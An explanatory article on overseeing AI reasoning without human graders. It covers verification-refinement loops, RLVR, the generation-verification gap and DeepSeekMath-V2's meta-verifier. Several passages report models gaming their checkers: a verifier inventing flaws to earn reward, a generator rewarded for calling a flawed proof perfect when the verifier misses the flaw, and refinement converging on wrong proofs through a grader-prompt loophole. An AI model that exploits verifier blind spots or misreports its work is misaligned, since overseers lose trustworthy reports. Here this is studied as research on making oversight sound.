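# Overseeing AI reasoning without human graders: how models might learn to verify, and what is unresolved

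## What does it mean to oversee reasoning without human graders?

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably or cheaply evaluate unaided. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem as one in which people can inspect only a small part of what a system does in training and must use that part to guide the rest. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it more demandingly, as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite both definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* and argue that AI will produce more work than humans can review long before that work exceeds expert understanding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

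Much of the research treats oversight as a question about training. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a paper on having AI systems argue against each other before a judge, addresses how to give a model accurate training supervision on tasks too complex for people to check directly. Researchers can study this problem with reasoning models, language models that write out long working before they answer. Mathematics problems are convenient for this because they have right answers, so researchers can measure whether a substitute for the human grader works. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) suggested that learning to verify without human-graded feedback "may be a key frontier" for models that improve themselves. How much human involvement this rules out depends on how the checking works.

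### The verification-refinement loop

A generator writes solutions. A verifier examines each solution and returns a verdict, either accept or reject, along with written feedback on what is wrong. One model can play both roles under different prompts. In Wu and Raghunathan's main experiments, both roles started from copies of the same small open model, Qwen3-8B.

1. The generator $G$ receives a problem $x$ and writes a first solution, $y_0$.
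2. In round $r$ the verifier $V$ reads the problem and the latest solution, and returns a verdict and feedback: $(v_r, f_r) \sim V(\cdot \mid x, y_{r-1})$.
3. If the verdict is "accept", the loop stops and that solution stands.
4. If the verdict is "reject", the generator reads the problem, its own last attempt and the feedback, and writes a revision: $y_r \sim G(\cdot \mid x, y_{r-1}, f_r)$.
5. The revision goes back to the verifier, until it accepts one or the loop reaches a limit of $R$ rounds.

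The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples its output, so a second run may produce a different one. These steps don't include the correct answer, so the verifier has to judge without it. If it accepts a wrong solution, the loop ends with that solution.

The loop improves a solution but doesn't change the model. Changing the model requires training, which for reasoning is usually reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open language models, introduced the name. Commonly, for each problem, a training program samples a group of answers from the model and scores each one with an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer. It then adjusts the model to make answers that scored above the group's average more probable and those that scored below it less probable.

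How hard the program pushes on answer $i$ depends on a quantity called the advantage. For a group of $G$ answers (here $G$ is just a number) with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two pass the check and score 1, and six fail and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Other terms in the full objective keep each update small. If all eight answers fail, the numerator of every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, however many mistakes it contains, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. With this kind of training, the model therefore learns nothing from a problem it never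 solves.

### A right answer from a wrong rule

A pupil has to reduce the fraction 16/64. The pupil strikes out the 6 on top and the 6 below, and writes 1/4.

Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, because dividing both numbers by 16 gives the same result. But the reasoning is invalid. The 6 in 16 means six units and the 6 in 64 means six tens, and neither is a common factor of the two numbers. Cancelling the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but that fraction equals 1/2. The rule happens to work for only four fractions below one with two-digit numerators and denominators, excluding trivial cases such as 10/20: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

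Suppose a generator produces the pupil's solution, which reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. An answer check gives it full marks because 1/4 matches the stored answer. If other attempts in the group failed, RLVR will then make the whole solution more probable, including the invalid cancellation.

A verifier that reads the working should reject this solution, in which only the final answer is right. But a bare "reject" doesn't tell the generator where the fault is, so the generator may well change the answer. An answer key also can't teach a verifier to reject this solution. One component of Wu and Raghunathan's training rewards the verifier when its verdict agrees with whether the final answer is correct, so here it rewards "accept".

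Useful feedback would be something like: "Striking out a digit is not division. Your rule turns 12/24 into 1/4, but 12/24 is 1/2. Look for a number that divides both 16 and 64." This identifies the faulty step, shows why it fails, and gives the generator something to do next.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use this fraction as an example of an error they call numerical coincidence. They had people examine correct answers with unsound reasoning from a small model trained on final answers alone. Of the 131 flaws counted, 22 were numerical coincidences. The largest group, with 34, was skipped preconditions, such as dividing by $x$ without checking that $x$ is not zero. They also tested stronger models on 32 questions and found unsound reasoning behind 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5-thinking and 12 of 25 from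 o4-mini. Those rates are probably higher than usual, because the team chose questions on which every correct answer from the small model had unsound reasoning.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) gives a less selective figure. In a sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another small model, about 26% of the responses with correct answers had flawed reasoning. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, judged the reasoning, so the figure is subject to Claude's grading errors. This evidence doesn't establish the exact rate for today's best models, but there is little doubt that models can reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built their method for a leading mathematical model around this problem, writing that "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning".

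A verifier can also reach the right verdict but give wrong feedback. Wu and Raghunathan describe a case in which a generator had to count certain triples of numbers and answered 54, when the true count was 48. A verifier with no special training correctly rejected the solution. But in its feedback, it recomputed the count, got 54 again, and concluded that "the final answer is actually correct". Scoring only the verdict would mark this verifier right, even though its feedback would give a generator no reason to change the answer.

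### Four jobs that people do

Talk of "human graders" or "human supervision" runs together several kinds of work, and a method that removes one may lean heavily on another.

- People can grade each output. Someone reads the solution to 16/64 and marks it. For DeepSeekMath-V2, mathematical experts scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed).
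- People can grade the criticism of outputs. Here someone reads the verifier's comment on the solution and marks the comment.
- People can write reference solutions. Someone reduces 16/64 properly, once, and a program or a model can then compare any number of attempts with that solution.
- People can write tests or rules. For the fraction, a test might require that whatever method the solution uses also gives 1/2 for 12/24. For a computer program it is a set of inputs with the outputs they should produce.

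Shao and colleagues first rewarded their verifier for predicting the score that experts gave a proof. But a verifier can earn that reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and inventing the flaws. So they asked experts to grade the verifier's analyses as well, and used those grades to train a second model, a meta-verifier, that checks whether the alleged flaws exist and justify the score. When they added the meta-verifier's mark to the reward, the average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier itself assigned those quality scores, so they are not fully independent evidence of improvement.

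Taken literally, "without human-graded feedback" means only that people don't grade the criticism. Experts could still mark every solution, write every reference and design every test. Wu and Raghunathan's own method, self-trained verification, trains a verifier to imitate the feedback it gives when it can see a reference solution. This method also needs nobody to mark the solutions, because they are compared automatically with the known answer. It needs a reference for every training problem, but the verifier works without one after training.

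Using reference solutions instead of human graders still reduces human work. Someone writes a reference solution once per problem, and it can be used to check every attempt at that problem. Critiques differ each time, so someone has to grade each new one, and a verifier that improves will soon write critiques quite unlike those in the old grading data.

### What people still supply

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods into five levels, according to which parts of the learning process people must still provide.

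| Level | Where scores and tasks come from | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| L0, per-instance human supervision | Each training problem comes with its own human answer, preference or judgment | A new target for every problem, and the problems |
| L1, human-grounded evaluation | A reusable evaluator applies human criteria to many solutions | The judgments, rubrics or examples behind the evaluator, and most tasks and environments |
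| L2, reward beyond human evaluation | Scores come from model confidence, agreement among samples, available references or outcomes in an environment | Most tasks and environments, and often the references, tests or rules |
| L3, experience beyond human design | Training also generates or discovers its own tasks and environments | Broad goals, constraints and starting conditions |
| L4, autonomous co-evolution | Scores, tasks and the model adapt together in a lasting loop | Intent, safety constraints and independent oversight |

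Yang and colleagues treat the answer keys in ordinary RLVR on mathematics as L0 supervision, although nobody grades anything while it runs, because every new problem needs a new answer. They place DeepSeekMath-V2 higher, at L1, because its verifier encodes experts' standards and can mark proofs the experts never saw.

References blur the boundaries between levels. Scoring against an available reference counts as L2, but Yang and colleagues add that writing a separate answer for every task remains close to per-instance supervision. This makes self-trained verification hard to classify, because its feedback comes from a model, which resembles L2, while its references may come from people one problem at a time, which resembles L0. The ladder is probably best read as classifying sources of supervision, with a single method able to draw on several.

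No system has reached the top rung yet. Some systems couple a program writer with a test writer, or a game player with improving copies of itself, but according to Yang and colleagues none is fully self-contained, because the software that runs the programs, the rules of the game, the source of tasks or the final objective still comes from outside. The ladder also ranks methods only by who does the work. A method can move up it and get worse, since each rung brings its own kind of error. For example, a confidence score can reinforce a mistake that all of a model's samples share, and an incomplete test can reward a program that does the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues argue that human intent remains but moves into evaluators, objectives, environments and occasional audits.

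### The four proposed signals

Wu and Raghunathan's suggestions for further work belong mostly around L2. In their conclusion they write that "other self-supervision signals may also be rich", a self-supervision signal being one that a program can compute without a person judging each output, and they name four:

- model uncertainty, for instance whether the model wavers at the step where the sixes disappear;
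- multiple references, so that the verifier can compare the attempt with more than one valid way of reducing 16/64;
- environment feedback, such as the result of running the cancelling rule as a program on 12/24;
- training the verifier on the generator's later improvement, so that feedback earns credit when the next attempt is better.

This is one sentence in a list of open questions, and the paper tests none of the four.

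They make very different demands on people. Uncertainty comes from the model alone, so in principle it could be used without references or tests, but then nothing outside the model would correct it. Using multiple references means people must write more reference solutions, unless models write them. Environment feedback shifts the work to whoever writes the tests and rules. Training on later improvement requires some way to tell that a revision is better, and in mathematics the easiest way is to check the answer key. That would fail with 16/64. A generator that took good feedback and reduced the fraction properly would still get 1/4, so both attempts would score the same against the key and the feedback would get no reward.

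## Why is verification argued to be the bottleneck for self-improving models?

All four signals are meant to improve the verifier, which Wu and Raghunathan argue limits both ways a reasoning model can improve itself. At test time, the verification-refinement loop is only as good as the verifier's verdicts and feedback. In self-training, a model writes many solutions, a check selects some of them, and training makes similar solutions more likely. In both cases, the model already produces some good attempts, and progress depends on telling them from the bad ones.

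### What a weak checker does with more compute

Suppose a generator solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are correct, and the verifier accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 190 of the 950 wrong ones. So 19% of the accepted solutions are correct, up from 5% of all attempts.

If the loop runs until the verifier accepts a solution, and each attempt is independent, the chance of an acceptance is about 24% after one attempt and over 99% after twenty. But an accepted solution is still correct only 19% of the time, however long the loop runs. The extra compute mostly replaces failures to find a solution with wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, so a model trained on the accepted solutions would learn mainly from errors.

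Real loops can do worse than this, because the generator revises in response to the verifier's objections. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes refinement that settles on a wrong proof which the generator and the grader both treat as basically correct. In one earlier system, the internal grader gave a proof perfect marks five times on 28 of 30 olympiad-style problems, and most of those proofs were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced this to a loophole in the grader's instructions, so the figure partly reflects one badly written prompt. Wu and Raghunathan saw a milder version with their untrained verifier, whose scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat.

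Drawing more samples doesn't make up for a weak verifier either. If a verifier picks the best of $N$ solutions and its scores have correlation $\rho$ with true quality, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives the expected gain as $\rho$ times a perfect verifier's gain. In a simulation with 4,096 samples, a verifier with $\rho = 0.5$ got 50.2% of the perfect verifier's gain. This assumes that the correlation holds among the highest-scoring solutions, but it would break down there if the generator had learned to exploit the verifier's errors.

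Final-answer labels can't teach a verifier where a solution went wrong. Wu and Raghunathan tested how much such feedback matters by giving a generator true verdicts. Accuracy on their "Hard" problems rose by 5.2 points when they replaced a stock message saying that the solution seemed incorrect with an untrained verifier's comments. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, separate detecting an error from locating it and correcting it. Their method has the model write one step at a time, name the first faulty step, and restart from the step before it. This brought self-correction gains of 15–31% when the model had true verdicts, but only matched or beat methods that rewrite the whole answer when it didn't. They treat failures of verification as the main obstacle.

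The most direct test of whether verification is the bottleneck is to change only the verifier. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. A model judged its own solutions and was trained to prefer those it had accepted. One round took Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 31.0% to 40.7%. A second round reached at most 43.3% with the model's own judgments, but 53.2% with true labels. This is good evidence that the verifier was a bottleneck, at least for this model. With several turns of its own feedback, the 12B version reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% with true labels, so its own judgments worked nearly as well as true labels.

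### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this dependence a formal definition. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of generator $f$ on a task, for instance its accuracy. A verifier $g$ assigns each answer a score $\hat{u}_g$, and a function $w$ turns that score into a weight, such as 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Write $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ for the generator's answers after this reweighting. The generation-verification gap is then

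$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f).$$

When $f$ and $g$ are the same model, the gap measures how much the model's own checking improves its answers. People also use the phrase for the difference between how well a model judges solutions and how well it produces them, but that difference can be large even when checking doesn't improve the answers. On the hard problem above, a verifier that rejected everything would be right 95% of the time but wouldn't help find a correct solution.

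For a single problem, suppose the generator is right with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts correct solutions at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$. The definition then reduces to

$$\text{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

With $p = 0.05$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, the gap is 14 points, a rise from 5% to 19%. The gap is zero if the verifier accepts right and wrong solutions equally often, or if the generator is always wrong or always right. It is negative if the verifier accepts wrong solutions more often than right ones, which might happen when the wrong ones look more polished.

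Song and colleagues found that on mathematics, the smallest models they tested had gaps at or below zero with nearly every way of checking, although these models solved some of the problems. On trivia questions, all gaps were below one point, even for a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that hasn't learned a fact has little to check an answer against.

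A problem can be easy to check in principle but still too hard for a particular model to check. Checking a filled Sudoku grid takes far less work than filling one, yet of the four Qwen-2 models tested on 4-by-4 puzzles, only the largest benefited from checking. It solved 8.8% of the puzzles before selection, and selection added 17 points.

The gap also shrinks over repeated rounds of training. If training reproduces the reweighted answers with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the model's score rises by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$, so improvement is not guaranteed when the gap is zero. When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The chance that a large set of samples contained at least one correct answer also fell. They suspect that the models couldn't recognise rare correct answers, so training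 made those answers rarer.

More recent work complicates the result on trivia. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with more training. So a model can have a gap on facts, depending on how much it has read about them. After training on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one.

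### Failed self-correction, and what has changed

Asking models to correct themselves gave poor results in 2023. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the true answers to decide when to stop, so the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Stopping this way raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the mathematics questions from 75.9% to 84.3%, but without the true answers its accuracy fell slightly.

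Two other papers from this period questioned whether language models find it easier to check answers than to produce them. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* found that models weren't reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at answering in the first place. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* addressed the classical result that many problems are easier to check than to solve, and argued that it should be irrelevant to the extent that a model is doing approximate retrieval. The result applies to procedures for checking and solving, which a model may not be carrying out.

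Later results are mixed. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found that open models often corrected errors planted in their reasoning, even without training for long reasoning. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that self-correction helped on every benchmark, on average across five models. The largest gains came on logic problems where a model can check a proposed answer condition by condition. On these problems, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 78.6% to 92.7%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. But Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, covered 29 open models and found that automatic revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-task pairs. The general claim that models cannot self-correct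 is out of date, but it remains hard to predict whether a given model can do so on a given task.

Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the right answer the first time. *VeriHarness* (2026), a study of checking on long tasks, offers a plausible answer. Several attempts at a task reveal disagreements that wouldn't appear in a single attempt. A checker can then focus on one disputed claim and look it up or recompute it. It can also use a list of past failures and checks, some of them written by people.

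### Picking one answer out of eight

A model that checks its own solutions can improve its results and still miss most of the possible gain. Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a study on the website of the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tested models on 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem and then picked one. GPT-5.4-mini wrote at least one correct solution for 54.7% of the problems but picked a correct one for only 41.9%. Jain reports that this recovered 36% of the gap in accuracy between a single attempt and a perfect choice among the eight. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%.

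The abstract doesn't give the accuracy of a single attempt, $s$, but the other numbers imply it:

$$\frac{41.9 - s}{54.7 - s} = 0.36 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{41.9 - 0.36 \times 54.7}{0.64} \approx 34.7.$$

GPT-5.4-mini solved about 30 problems with a single attempt and 36 when it chose among its attempts, while a perfect choice would have solved 47. The model's checking therefore improved its results by about seven points, but a perfect choice would have added nearly thirteen more.

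Jain also concludes, on much weaker evidence, that the shortfall grows with ability and that outside verifiers help only if they are at least as capable as the generator. The first claim rests on a comparison of two models. The second rests on a stronger verifier that raised the score by 3.5 points and a weaker one that lowered it by 2.3. Those changes amount to three and two problems out of 86, and chance could easily produce either. The shortfall of eleven problems is harder to attribute to chance, though some of it may come from how the model chose between solutions. *V1* (2026) found that models select better when they compare solutions in pairs than when they score each one alone.

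### Training a model only to check

If verification holds models back, then training them to verify should improve them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models in two ways, for 1,000 steps each, in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. One was ordinary RLVR on solving mathematics problems. In the other, the model solved problems and a program labelled each solution by comparing it with the reference answer. The model was rewarded only for judging correctly whether its solution was right, not for solving the problem.

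| Qwen2.5 model | Trained to | Accuracy on six mathematics tests (%) | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy when judging another model's solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | (untrained) | – | – | 45.6 |
| 1.5B | solve | 20.2 | 1,604 | 46.0 |
| 1.5B | verify | 21.7 | 1,227 | 62.3 |
| 3B | (untrained) | – | – | 59.8 |
| 3B | solve | 28.5 | 3,273 | 55.2 |
| 3B | verify | 29.5 | 1,936 | 65.7 |
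| 7B | (untrained) | – | – | 64.5 |
| 7B | solve | 38.9 | 4,458 | 68.8 |
| 7B | verify | 38.4 | 1,152 | 69.5 |

Models trained only to verify solved about as many problems on average as models trained to solve them, and used fewer tokens (words or parts of words). At 7B, they used about a quarter as many. They did worse on some tests, though. On the 2025 AIME problems, the 7B verifier scored 11.7%, against 18.1% for the model trained to solve. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best averages, 22.7% at 1.5B and 40.3% at 7B.

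Chen and colleagues describe a one-way transfer, in which learning to verify improves solving but learning to solve does little to improve verifying. The table supports this for the two smaller models. At 7B, however, training to solve raised judging accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training to verify. The asymmetry may be limited to small models, and the study tested none larger than 7B. The table also omits the untrained models' scores on the mathematics tests, so it doesn't show how much either kind of training raised those scores.

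This suggests that verification is a good training signal. It is weaker evidence that verification is the bottleneck, because training on solving alone reached nearly the same accuracy. The method also rewards only verdicts and takes its labels from an answer key, so it doesn't address the harder problem of training models to give useful feedback.

### Three objections

Two studies found that reasoning models rarely correct wrong answers by checking them. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what eight reasoning models do after first reaching an answer. Over 90% of the further reflection left the answer unchanged, and all of it together added between 1.4 and 3.5 points of accuracy. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering fixed only five wrong answers, and all five fixes were to formatting. Better generators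 may need less checking, but the same results would also be expected if the models were poor checkers. There were plenty of wrong answers left to catch, and the models mostly confirmed them.

Nor does a stronger generator make the quality of checking matter less. Zhang gives the change in accuracy from one revision as

$$\Delta = (1 - \text{Acc}_0)\,R - \text{Acc}_0\,H,$$

where $\text{Acc}_0$ is the accuracy before revision, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils. One model in Zhang's study repaired 48.1% and spoiled 4.2%. It started at 79.5% and gained 6.5 points. A model with the same two rates that started at 95% would lose 1.6 points. As generators improve, there is less to gain from checking, and a verifier has to make fewer false alarms to be worth using at all.

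A better counterexample comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few worked examples. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), selection already recovered about 95% of what a perfect choice among the candidates would have achieved. A system that generated better candidates raised accuracy by almost ten points, and nearly all of that gain came from the candidates, so generation was the bottleneck. But the system can test each candidate against the worked examples, so the puzzles themselves provide much of the verification.

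The second objection is that some tasks are no easier to check than to do. Dang and colleagues point out that a grader may not know how to solve the problem either. It might notice a gap in a proof but be unable to tell whether the gap is minor or fatal, which makes its scores a poor measure of progress. This seems right, but it limits what a model can do alone more than it undermines the argument that verification is the bottleneck. Where checking is no easier than solving, the model needs outside information to improve. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that self-improvement has gone furthest where reliable checks such as proof checkers exist, though it calls this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

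The remaining objection is that gains attributed to verification may come from extra compute. Huang and colleagues had copies of a model debate their answers, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 76.7% to 83.0% with nine responses per question. A majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) found that a trained verifier needed eight times the compute to match majority voting, and 128 times to beat majority voting's best result by 3.8%. Any claim that verification improves results therefore needs a comparison at equal compute.

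Wu and Raghunathan compared rounds of revision with an equal number of fresh attempts, using the verifier to choose among the fresh attempts. Revision worked better for two of their three generators. The third, whose training had rewarded only its first attempt, did better with fresh attempts, probably because it had never learned to use feedback. A better verifier helped it with both methods.

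## Can a model's repeated checks replace human graders?

Improving a verifier requires labelled training data, but proofs have no answer key to supply the labels. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025), experts graded the early data, but in the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by the model replaced human annotation of new proofs. Several smaller projects have since tried to do without expert grades from the start.

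### Rewarding the criticism as well as the score

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems from contests listed on Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics website. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and experts scored a random sample as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier then read each proof, listed any flaws and gave its own score $s'$. If the expert's score was $s$, the verifier's reward was

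$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

A verifier that gives 0 to a worthless proof earns 1, and one that gives it 0.5 earns 0.5. The listed flaws don't enter this formula, so the full reward also includes the meta-verifier's mark for the criticism:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. The meta-verifier's mark, $R_{\text{meta}}$, is 0 if none of the alleged flaws is real, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if they all hold up and the analysis is otherwise accurate. Because the terms multiply, a correct score backed by invented flaws now earns nothing.

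The meta-verifier's own marks rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and there is also some independent evidence that grading the criticism helps. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, trained a proof verifier on expert annotations and tested its verdicts on 94 other proofs. It rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs when training rewarded only the verdict, and 72.1% when it also rewarded the explanation. With so few proofs, that difference is only suggestive.

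The same study also measured how often models reject invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. It tested eleven models on 888 model-written proofs annotated by experts. The share of invalid proofs rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted only if the model's reasons agreed with the experts'.

DeepSeek's meta-verifier is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no flaws as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors, so it catches invented flaws but not missed ones. This weakness does little harm while expert scores are available, because a verifier that passes a worthless proof then gets $R_{\text{score}} = 0$.

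Shao and colleagues next used the verifier to train the generator. They had found that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in one response tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. So they rewarded both parts of the response:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z).$$

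$R_Y$ is the verifier's score $s$ for the proof, $Z$ is the generator's written self-assessment, and $s'$ is the score the generator gives its own proof. A sound proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0 if the self-assessment calls it perfect, but 0.24 if the self-assessment accurately describes its flaws.

This encourages the generator to admit errors, but only those the verifier can detect. Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw that the verifier misses, so that $s = 1$. A generator that also gives itself 1 gets the full reward, while one that reports the flaw and gives itself 0 gets only 0.76.

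### How the automatic labels work

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and annotators needed more time to find them. Shao and colleagues first gave the annotators several verifier analyses of each proof, so the annotators mostly had to decide whether the reported flaws were real, which is what the meta-verifier does.

1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the model writes $m$ meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it.
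3. A program looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least $k$ of them are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported flaw survives in any analysis, the proof gets the label 1.
5. The program discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks. They don't give the rate of agreement or the values of $n$, $m$ and $k$, so it is hard to tell how often the labels were wrong.

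The pipeline still depends on a lot of human grading. Experts scored the first proofs, graded the analyses that trained the meta-verifier, and annotated new proofs in the earlier rounds, and people wrote the marking rules. Every automatic label comes from a model trained on that work, so the last two rounds still depended on human grading, which they extended to new proofs.

### What 64 checks can find

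Take the simplest case, in which $k = 1$ and the meta-verifications confirm every real flaw. If one analysis finds a particular flaw with probability $p$, and the analyses are independent, then at least one of $n$ analyses finds it with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

DeepSeekMath-V2 uses 64 analyses per proof on its hardest problems. Suppose each analysis independently has probability $p$ of finding a flaw in the proof. If $p = 0.01$, the chance that at least one analysis finds the flaw is about 0.47. If $p = 0.2$, the chance that all 64 miss it is less than one in a million. If $p = 0$, the model never finds the flaw, however many analyses it writes.

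The same formula applies to false alarms. If an analysis of a sound proof has a 1% chance of inventing a flaw that survives meta-verification, 64 analyses will mark down 47% of sound proofs. Raising $k$ to 2 reduces both this rate and the chance of catching a real flaw with $p = 0.01$ to 13%. Repetition therefore helps only to the extent that real flaws survive the process more often than invented ones.

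The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. All 64 analyses come from the same model, and if it has never learned why a certain step is invalid, sampling it again won't help. Suppose that half of all flaws have $p = 0.2$ and the other half have $p = 0$. A single analysis finds 10% of flaws on average, but 64 analyses would find only half of them, compared with 99.9% if each analysis had a 10% chance of finding every flaw.

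Figures from Kong and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Their final verifier reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time, a rule they take from *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025). The middle column below shows what would happen if the eight readings were independent and every proof of a given kind had the same chance of passing a reading.

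| | One reading | Eight readings, if independent | Eight readings, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid proofs rejected | 77.0% | over 99.99% | 85.0% |
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 19% | 79.4% |

The eight readings mostly agreed. This kept valid proofs from being wrongly rejected, but it also meant that 15% of the invalid ones passed all eight readings. The sample was again only the 94 held-out proofs, but the gap between the 85% of invalid proofs caught and nearly 100% is too large to be due to chance.

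Using a different model might help less than hoped. Kong and colleagues compared the invalid proofs accepted by GPT-5.5 and by a much weaker open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B. Faulty reasoning and incomplete or badly connected arguments accounted for 88% of GPT-5.5's misses and 84% of the weaker model's. The two models therefore miss similar kinds of error, but this comparison doesn't show whether they accept the same invalid proofs.

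Changing how a model reads a proof seems more promising than repeating the same reading. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each proof as self-contained pieces, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then check each piece separately. Over repeated runs on competition proofs, this method found about 90% of the faulty steps, no more than repeated readings of the whole proof did. But on 100 research papers containing errors that their authors later corrected, it found considerably more errors than repeated reading. *Pessimistic Verification* reports something similar for a method that checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. This method was the most efficient of the three tested in that paper.

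### Who graded the competition results

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. It revises the best proofs using the criticism, stopping after 16 rounds or when one proof passes all 64 checks. People then graded the highest-scoring proofs from three contests, but the system's own verifier graded some of the other results.

| Test | Graded by | Result |
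|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025, 6 problems | Experts | 5 solved, 83.3% of the points |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024, 6 problems | Experts | 4 solved and partial credit on another, 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, a US undergraduate contest, 12 problems | Experts | 11 solved, 118 of 120 points (best human score: 90) |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | DeepSeek's experts | Ahead of Google DeepMind's DeepThink on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |
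| 91 problems at the level of China's high-school league | Its own verifier | Ahead of GPT-5-Thinking-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas |
| IMO Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Its own verifier | Scores rose with more rounds of self-revision |

The expert-graded results are good evidence that the checks work on contest mathematics. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and where the system failed, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek had trained its generator to score well with this verifier and the other two models had no such training. If the verifier overlooks some kind of flaw, DeepSeek's generator is the most likely of the three to have learned to produce it.

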